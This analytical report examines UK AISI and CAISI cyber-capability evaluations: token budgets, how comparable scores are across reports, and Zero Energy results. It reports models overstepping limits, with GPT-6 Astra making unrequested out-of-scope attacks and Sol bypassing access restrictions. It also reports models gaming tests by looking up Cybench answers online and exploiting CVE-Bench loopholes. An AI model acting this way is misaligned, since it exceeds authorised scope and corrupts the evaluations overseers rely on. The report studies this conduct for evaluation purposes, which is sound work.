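Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 12% and 29.2%, because the standard error of a 12% rate over 499 runs is about 1.5 percentage points. At least some of the runs behind the 29.2% must also be different, since no number of attacks out of 499 rounds to that figure (145 gives 29.1% and 146 gives 29.3%).

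Astra's 29.2% and Sol's 6.3% are consistent with 48 runs each, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. This is the smallest equal number of runs that fits both percentages, but larger numbers fit too, so 48 is only a guess. If it is right, two models with the same underlying rate would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, so even a test this small would support a real difference.

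The two figures may also measure different things. The card's 60 runs are those in which Astra "exhibits this behavior", which could mean anything from a first malicious step to a completed attack. Including incomplete attacks would not explain the gap, however, because the card's figure should then be higher than a count of completed attacks, and it is lower. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, so the later figure may come from a revised simulation or from scenarios more likely to provoke an attack.

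The safest comparison between the models is Astra's 29.2% against Sol's 6.3%, because UK AISI published those figures together. The system card's summary of UK AISI's findings gives 12% for Astra but no figure for Sol. Comparing that 12% with Sol's 6.3% would mix two experiments and make the increase look much smaller.

The card reports that Astra's out-of-scope behaviour fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500 when UK AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits. The model was the same, so the drop can't reflect a change in its hacking ability. Most of the behaviour depended on how Astra interpreted an unclear boundary, although two runs still went out of scope after the instructions were clarified.

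### More able or more inclined?

A model completes an unrequested attack only if it starts one and then succeeds. The rate is therefore a product:

share of runs with a completed attack = share of runs in which the model starts one × share of those attacks that succeed

The first factor mostly reflects the model's tendency and the second its ability. Many combinations of the two produce the published rates of 6.3% for Sol and 29.2% for Astra. The factors in each row are invented, but they multiply to those rates.

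| What changed | Sol starts an attack | Sol succeeds | Astra starts an attack | Astra succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability only | 40% | 15.8% | 40% | 73% |
| Tendency only | 8.6% | 73% | 40% | 73% |
| Both | 20% | 31.5% | 40% | 73% |

In the first row, Sol goes out of bounds as often as Astra but usually fails. In the second row, Sol is as skilled as Astra but more restrained. The difference matters for safety because if a model is willing to try attacks but fails at them, a more skilled successor may be dangerous.

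To separate the two, UK AISI could publish how often each model started an attack, whether or not it finished. To measure ability without the question of permission, it could also put the same target within scope, tell every model to attack it, and compare the success rates. Running Sol with the explicit ban would show whether the two models respond equally well to clear limits.

Even these tests would not completely separate ability from restraint. A weaker model may appear restrained only because it is not capable enough to come up with the idea of attacking an outside target. Success in a simulation also depends partly on how readily the language models that write the responses let an attack work.

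Other tests show that ability did increase. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared Astra with Sol on tasks involving real software and hardware. Astra did better at the easy, medium and hard levels and found previously unknown vulnerabilities that Sol had missed. Most medium and hard tasks remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the highest level. There is less evidence about whether Astra was more inclined to start attacks. UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate than the older models. This suggests that it also started more attacks, but Help Net Security gives numbers only for completed ones.

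In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and it sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets were simulated, the 29.2% would be much weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network. UK AISI did not find this possibility fully reassuring, because in earlier incidents models from other developers had wrongly described real environments as simulated before going out of bounds.

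### Findings inside a system card

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. In one test, OpenAI gave them extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a second flag in a nearby system they were not supposed to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. In another test, Sol tried to get around a warning or access restriction in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra.

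Both sets of results can be correct. OpenAI's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, and that training may have generalised better to the planted flag than to UK AISI's scenarios. Astra may also have suspected it was being tested, which could have led it to avoid an obvious trap in one experiment and treat outside targets as fictional in another, though nobody has shown that this happened.

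In these results, neither model is consistently better behaved than the other. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, says that Astra is stronger at "staying within its authorized scope" and does not mention UK AISI's contrary evidence. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticised the launch announcement for the same omission. Socket has a commercial interest because it sells software security tools, but anyone can check its criticism against OpenAI's documents.

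Publishing through a system card gave the public UK AISI's warning, including its limitations, on the day of release, whereas the 2024 joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out four weeks after the model. The disadvantage is that the developer writes the card, and the findings appear alongside the developer's own tests. The Astra card showed that Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's tests, but UK AISI's comparison, in which Astra did worse, came out 25 days later.

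System cards also make the public record harder to follow. UK AISI's scores for GPT-5.5 differed between that model's card and the institute's own report. OpenAI revised the Astra card several times in September, though the card's change log lists no changes to UK AISI's findings. Someone tracking the institute's results has to check its own reports, every developer's card and the later versions of each.

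### Zero Energy and other models since June

UK AISI's December 1 results on Zero Energy directly compare Astra's and Sol's hacking ability. The institute spent five months building this simulated network, which has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to the goal. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while Sol never succeeded.

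Press accounts do not give Sol's number of attempts, but the gap is convincing even if Sol made only a few. If it made three, the two models completed 26 runs in total, including three failures, and the probability that all three failures would be Sol's by chance is 1 in 2,600.

Both Astra models had a 100% success rate, but GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. It took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about two and a half times as many attempts with the newer model.

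The result is weaker as evidence about real companies, because a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than UK AISI intended and there was no security team to notice them. UK AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. If Sol had the same advantages, these problems affect its comparison with Astra much less than they affect claims about well-defended networks. UK AISI ran the tests without internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI called the results a minimum estimate of what the models could do and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

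UK AISI has published much less about the other major American models of the period. As of October 26, its blog listed no separate report on the hacking ability of Gemini 4 or any Claude 5 model.

| Model | UK AISI's published finding on hacking ability | Reference model | Number given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | No successes; attempts not given in press accounts |
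| GPT-6 Astra | Solved Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 of 12 runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | No separate report by October 26 | None | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | No separate report by October 26 | None | None |
| Gemini 4 | No separate report by October 26 | None | None |

The developers' system cards may contain further findings that the blog leaves out. Some of these models may also be among the unnamed American models in the joint assessment of Kimi K3. CAISI's own reports since June cover Chinese models.

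The Astra card also cites UK AISI tests suggesting that the length of tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning may have grown about tenfold. The card's summary does not identify the model used for comparison, and the finding is not specific to hacking.

OpenAI said UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The model had been on sale for two weeks when the results came out.

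### The American order of June 2026

In the United States, the executive order of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave security agencies a larger role in testing. It directed the Treasury and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, to set up within 60 days a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The process also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet it, working with officials from the White House and other agencies, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*.

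CAISI still has a role in this system but does not run it. Assessments under the order may build on CAISI's existing evaluations, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The May draft did not include the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, among the officials to be consulted, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version added him.

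Developers that choose to give the government early access do so under confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. These terms require the government to protect companies' secrets, which gives companies a reason to share unreleased models but makes the public less likely to see the results. In 2024, US AISI ran a public benchmark and published each model's score on every task. Under the order, a classified process produces the scores that determine whether a model is covered, so outsiders can't check which reference models the agencies used or how large the differences were.

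CAISI was already keeping most of its findings on unreleased American models private before June, so the order probably isn't the only reason for the lack of public results.

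## How far scores from different reports can be compared

Readers can compare scores within the same report, but rarely between reports. The table shows how the institutes measured hacking ability in each report. "TLO" stands for The Last Ones.

| Institute and date | Tested model and access | Reference models | Tasks | Attempts, limit and uncertainty | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, May 2024 | Five unnamed public models | Each other | 105 CTFs | Best of 3 attempts | Best models solved over half the high school tasks |
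| Both, Nov 2024 | October Sonnet, before release | June Sonnet, GPT-4o, o1-preview | 47 British CTFs; Cybench | 10 attempts; 100 messages on Cybench; standard errors | Slight gain on British tasks, none on Cybench |
| Both, Dec 2024 | o1, early version | Both Sonnets, GPT-4o, o1-preview | Same two sets | Same | 45% against 35% on Cybench; 79% against 90% on British non-expert tasks |
| CAISI, Sept and Dec 2025 | DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking, public | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Cybench, CVE-Bench | No error bars in the score table | V3.1 and K2 Thinking 40%, GPT-5 73.5% on Cybench |
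| UK AISI, Dec 2025 | Over 30 unnamed systems | Best score so far | Part of the British CTF suite | Average of 10 attempts | Apprentice level from about 10% to 50% |
| UK AISI, Apr 2026 | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, older models | British CTFs, TLO, Cooling Tower | 5 attempts, 50M tokens on harder CTFs; 10 attempts, 100M on TLO | First to finish TLO, 3 of 10 |
| UK AISI, Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5, before release | Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.7 | 95 CTFs, TLO, Cooling Tower | 10 attempts on TLO; 95% margins in OpenAI's card | 71.4% against 68.6% on expert tasks |
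| UK AISI, May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint; GPT-5.5 | Leading models since late 2024 | British CTFs, both ranges | 2.5M tokens on CTFs; 95% bootstrap bands | Both above the 4.7-month trend |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, public | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini | Part of CTF-Archive-Diamond | 95% intervals on the combined scale | About 8 months behind, across five fields |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, public | Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 | ExploitBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond | 300 messages; 1M weighted tokens; standard errors | About 4 months behind |
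| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, V4 Pro, public | Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and others | 70 CTFs, TLO | 5 attempts, 2.5M tokens; 10 attempts, 100M on TLO | 4 to 7 months behind |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3, before weights release | GLM-5.2, unnamed US models | ExploitBench, TLO | 10 attempts, 100M tokens on TLO; 95% intervals on ExploitBench | 17 steps against 28.5 |
| UK AISI, Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 | Simulated out-of-scope targets | Share of runs | 29.2% against 6.3% made unrequested attacks |
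| UK AISI, Dec 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | 11 and 12 completed runs | Both always succeeded, Sol never |

Within a report, the testers generally ran the reference models on the same tasks with a common scaffold, which removes many problems from the comparison. If a task is broken, for example, every model fails it and the gap between their scores stays about the same. Some comparisons are still uneven. On TLO, for instance, the oldest models had a tenth of the newest models' token limit.

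Even the error bars mean different things in different reports. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gives standard errors for ExploitBench, while the joint Kimi K3 report two weeks later gives 95% intervals. Those intervals are about twice as wide as standard-error bars, so the same result would look half as precise in the second report. On TLO, UK AISI shaded the range from the worst attempt to the best. That range tends to widen with more attempts, while a standard error shrinks.

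### Changes that leave the model's name the same

Repairs to tools or prompts can raise a score. The October Sonnet's average on Cybench rose by 3.3 points in a month, perhaps partly because US AISI had changed its agent. A score alone doesn't show problems such as refusals and faulty tool use. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how AISI checked 6,390 transcripts, the records of what its agents did, and found both.

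Revising the task set can change the same model's average score. UK AISI's July 2026 comparison used 70 tasks, eight of them at expert level, while the GPT-5.5 results imply about 21 expert tasks in the full suite of roughly 96. A model that solved all the easier tasks and half the expert ones would average 94% on the smaller set and 89% on the full suite.

A larger budget raised one recent model's 80% time horizon from about 40 minutes to four hours. A new checkpoint may also have helped raise Mythos Preview's completions of TLO from three to six, although chance could explain that increase.

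Safeguards also affect scores. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the leading American models built complete exploits for an average of 20 of 41 vulnerabilities with their system-level safeguards disabled. The public versions have those safeguards on, so a tester with ordinary access would probably record lower scores for the same models. UK AISI also repeated the attempts that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused, so refusals did not count as a lack of skill.

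### How success rises with the token budget

An attempt that fails with 2.5 million tokens might have succeeded with 20 million. McFadyen and colleagues therefore plot a curve of success against tokens used. At a budget of t tokens, the score is

S(t) = number of attempts that succeed within t tokens / number of all attempts

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task. Four succeed, after 1, 4, 20 and 45 million tokens, and the fifth fails. The score is 20% with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, 40% with 10 million and 80% with 50 million. Testers can run the model with the largest budget and read off the scores for smaller ones, as long as the agent doesn't change its approach to suit the limit.

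UK AISI and Irregular published the first results of their joint work on how token and turn limits affect scores in March 2026. Each ran some of its private tasks on models released before and during November 2025. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, about 10 to 50 times the usual limits. Both older and newer models did better with the higher limits, but the newer ones improved more.

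AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model might go from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, which is about 5 points per doubling. The next 5 points would require 100 million tokens.

An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Irregular proposed choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget grows, this cost falls at first because more attempts succeed, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but a well-funded attacker might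 be willing to spend more.

Longer tasks need larger token budgets. UK AISI compared human completion times for 78 of its hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each task. The fit implies that a task that takes a human ten times as long takes an agent about five to ten times as many tokens. No model finished TLO with fewer than 30 million tokens.

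#### Older and newer models

A modest message limit probably lowered the October Sonnet's score very little, since doubling the limit barely raised its score on Cybench. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, including o3, released in April 2025. UK AISI plotted the different gains of older and newer models as curves but did not give a separate figure for each group.

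A low token budget can hide progress between models, as the steeper trend in time horizons at 50 million tokens suggests, but it can also exaggerate that progress. Newer models solve harder tasks and use fewer tokens on the tasks that older models can already solve, and these two improvements affect the gap between old and new models at different budgets. In an invented example, an older model needs 6 million tokens for each of ten routine tasks, while a newer one needs 1 million. The newer model can also solve ten hard tasks, using 20 million tokens on each, but the older model can't solve them.

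| Token budget | Older model | Newer model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 50 points |
| 10 million | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0 points |
| 50 million | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 50 points |

The gap between the two models' scores comes entirely from efficiency at the smallest budget and entirely from the hard tasks at the largest. A tester who used only the middle budget would conclude that the models were equally good.

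A smaller budget on TLO would have hidden most of the difference between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6, because the two models progressed at a similar rate until about step 11.

#### When more tokens don't help

A model that runs out of tokens might not do much better with a larger budget. UK AISI led the cyber part of an international testing exercise in 2025. One unnamed model in that exercise reached the limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that doubling the limit barely improved the model's success rate. The model may have been using its tokens unproductively.

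The effect of a larger budget also varies by field. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that nearly doubling an already large budget raised the score by only 0.3 percentage points. A correction estimated for one test therefore can't be applied to another.

*CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model for cybersecurity, argues that a Cybench score without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model". That claim is too strong for the October Sonnet but a reasonable warning about newer models. The paper also says that a score based on the best of several attempts can't be plotted on the same axis as a score from single attempts at a fixed budget.

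Smaller tests may still be enough to rank models. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* found that 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens could distinguish successive generations. The full evaluation took five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. But the paper also found that it was hard to predict which additional tasks a new model would solve, so short runs may show that a model has improved without showing what it can now do.

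### Answers found online

In November 2025, CAISI published a review of transcripts from its past tests. It found three instances in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench task by finding the answer online, and one in which o3 did. It found none for the other models it checked, including GPT-4o, Opus 4, DeepSeek R1 and three versions of Claude Sonnet.

Contestants and organizers have posted solutions to many of Cybench's tasks online. In one attempt, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for "HTB", which matched the flag's format, and submitted the result. A model can do this even with a solution published after its training ended, so checking the training data wouldn't reveal the problem.

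CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains how it searched them:

1. CAISI gave each transcript to three language models, with a list of known kinds of cheating and examples of what should and shouldn't count.
2. It also gave them the task's original score and the intended solution. Without the solution, the reviewers had sometimes mistaken legitimate but unusual methods for cheating.
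3. Each reviewer returned a confidence from 1 to 10, a reason and the numbers of the relevant messages.
4. CAISI counted detections with an average confidence of at least 5, and people checked every reported case of successful cheating.

The reviewers could still have missed some cases, so the four instances are a minimum.

#### How much the scores change

CAISI's review doesn't include corrected scores, but if the transcripts come from the same runs as the published score, the cases it found raised GPT-5's Cybench score of 73.5% by at most 7.5 points. If GPT-5 solved three of the 40 tasks only by looking up the answers, and did so in every attempt, counting those attempts as failures would lower its score to 66%. If it did so in only one of ten attempts at each of the three tasks, the score would fall by 0.75 points.

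Even at 66%, GPT-5 would be well ahead of Opus 4, at 46.9%, and DeepSeek V3.1, at 40%. The four cases don't change the main result, but they slightly exaggerate progress over time, because the only two models that succeeded this way were among the newer ones.

CVE-Bench may have a larger problem. Models are supposed to attack a web application through a specific known vulnerability, but several caused the required effect another way. GPT-4o, for instance, knocked a server offline by flooding it with random data. Several models found loopholes in the same tasks. CAISI's review covered only 15 tasks, so solving one entirely through a loophole would add almost 7 points to a model's average. Older models used loopholes too, so the problem doesn't consistently favour newer ones.

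According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI had not told models in its Cybench prompts to avoid looking up flags or walkthroughs. It rewrote its instructions and decided to restrict internet access in cyber tests to installing software packages and visiting approved sites. These changes should make later scores more accurate but harder to compare with earlier ones.

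UK AISI ran a similar check with an automated monitor in 2026. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of test runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The British suite had 95 tasks that spring, so 475 runs would be five attempts at each. The percentages include attempts to cheat that failed.

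*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability results and knows of no successful cheating in them. AISI also found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. This makes it less likely that cheating explains the rise in British scores. But reviewers can miss cases, and even a few could change the order of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on expert tasks, where they differ by about three successes in 105 attempts.

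### Is there a chain from 2024 to 2026?

A series of overlapping tests could cover the whole period even if no single test does. If models A and B attempted one test, and B and C attempted a harder one, A and C could be compared through B's results. This works only if B scores above zero and below 100% on both tests. If B failed everything on the harder test, for example, its score would show that the test was too hard for it, but not how far it was behind C.

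The published record has several partial links but no complete chain that an outsider can check.

#### The British task series

The longest series is in UK AISI's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview. AISI charted models from GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2022, to Mythos Preview on non-expert and apprentice tasks, with the same limit of 2.5 million tokens throughout. The series can't be used to measure the latest progress, because the best models had already solved nearly all of these easier tasks by 2026.

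The tasks also appear to have changed. In November 2024 the suite had 29 non-expert tasks. The 70 tasks that UK AISI chose in July 2026 for historical comparisons include only 18 at that level, so at least 11 of the original tasks must have been left out or given a different rating.

UK AISI's chart for practitioner and expert tasks covers only models released since August 2025, tested with up to 50 million tokens. Those models' scores can link the easier tasks to the harder ones, but combining this chart with the one for easier tasks would mix different token limits as well as difficulty levels.

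#### GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7 on TLO

The same April report includes UK AISI's TLO runs of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and of GPT-4o, which was a reference model in both 2024 reports. This allows a direct comparison between a 2024 model and a 2026 one on the same network, but only up to 10 million tokens, where the older models' runs ended. That is enough to compare partial progress but not completed attacks.

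Including GPT-4o doesn't make the 2024 scores comparable with TLO scores, because the earlier tests used different tasks. A single weak model is also a poor basis for converting between the tests' scales, which would take several models with a spread of results on both tests.

#### Cybench and CAISI's scale

Cybench allows the clearest comparison between 2024 and 2025 because the 40 tasks stayed the same. o1 averaged 34.5% in December 2024, and GPT-5 scored 73.5% in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, a difference of 39 points. About 28 points remain after subtracting the full 7.5 points for answers found online and another 3.3 for a shift like the one seen with the October Sonnet. A better scaffold or a larger budget could account for some of the rest, but the models probably improved substantially.

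The Cybench series can't continue far into 2026, since Mythos Preview solved every challenge Anthropic gave it. CAISI's combined cyber scale is the best candidate for linking earlier models to later ones, because it includes old Cybench results and scores from harder tests. But its method assumes that a task is equally difficult for every model, and a better scaffold, a larger budget or access to an online answer makes a task easier. If newer models had these advantages and older ones didn't, the scale would overstate the improvement.

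To check whether scores from different reports are comparable, outsiders would need the results for each task and the scaffold, budget and internet access rules for every run. US AISI published task-level results in 2024, but the scores reported in 2026 are mostly averages.

#### The break after TLO

TLO gives a common measure for models from the first half of 2026, including Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's result extends the series to July. But the joint K3 assessment didn't name the leading American models, so their average of 28.5 steps can't be attributed to particular releases.

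The December results come from a different network, Zero Energy. Sol never succeeded there and both Astra models always did, so the results show that the Astra models did better but not by how much. UK AISI could make up for the change of network by publishing results for all three models on TLO, although TLO might already be too easy for the strongest of them.

### Criticism of static tests and plans for new ones

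Security researchers outside the institutes have argued that existing tests no longer measure what advanced models can do. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said current tests measure only "bare bones fundamentals". He said Armadin's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts. Armadin sells automated security testing, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the results on Cybench support his point about public benchmarks.

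*AgentCyberRange* (2026) criticises tests that begin partway through an attack. Its open set of simulated networks requires agents to break in from outside, explore the internal network and take over several machines. Leading systems completed some of these tasks, but their results were inconsistent across runs and they triggered honeypots, decoys meant to expose attackers. TLO starts after the attacker has gained network access and imposes no penalty for being noticed, so it wouldn't measure an agent's ability to break in or avoid detection.

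*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested the effect of an active defence. Across the paper's simulated networks, AI attackers succeeded in 41–100% of cases without defenders and 0–55% with AI defenders. In one military scenario, a defender based on Opus 4.6 kept the attacker from taking over any of 15 machines. A model's high score on an undefended network can therefore be a poor guide to how well it would attack a defended one.

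Defended tests make it harder to compare results over time. If the testers upgrade the defending model, the attacker's score may fall even though the attacker hasn't changed. For scores to stay comparable, they would need to keep running new attackers against an old version of the defender.

Besides building defended ranges, UK AISI plans to study how AI-assisted attacks perform on real systems. It has already tested several models on a copy of its own research platform with the same defences as the live version, and reported that all of them found weaknesses worth fixing. This test is more realistic, but the platform is a single system and changes whenever AISI fixes what a model finds, so it can't easily provide a continuous series of scores.

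The institute also plans to report results at several token budgets and to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which extra tokens stop helping a model solve harder tasks. CAISI has been adopting a revised version of CVE-Bench with fewer loopholes, and it has urged benchmark developers to specify what agents may use, including the internet. If the two bodies also reran a few older models whenever they changed a test, readers could separate the effect of the new test from the models' progress.
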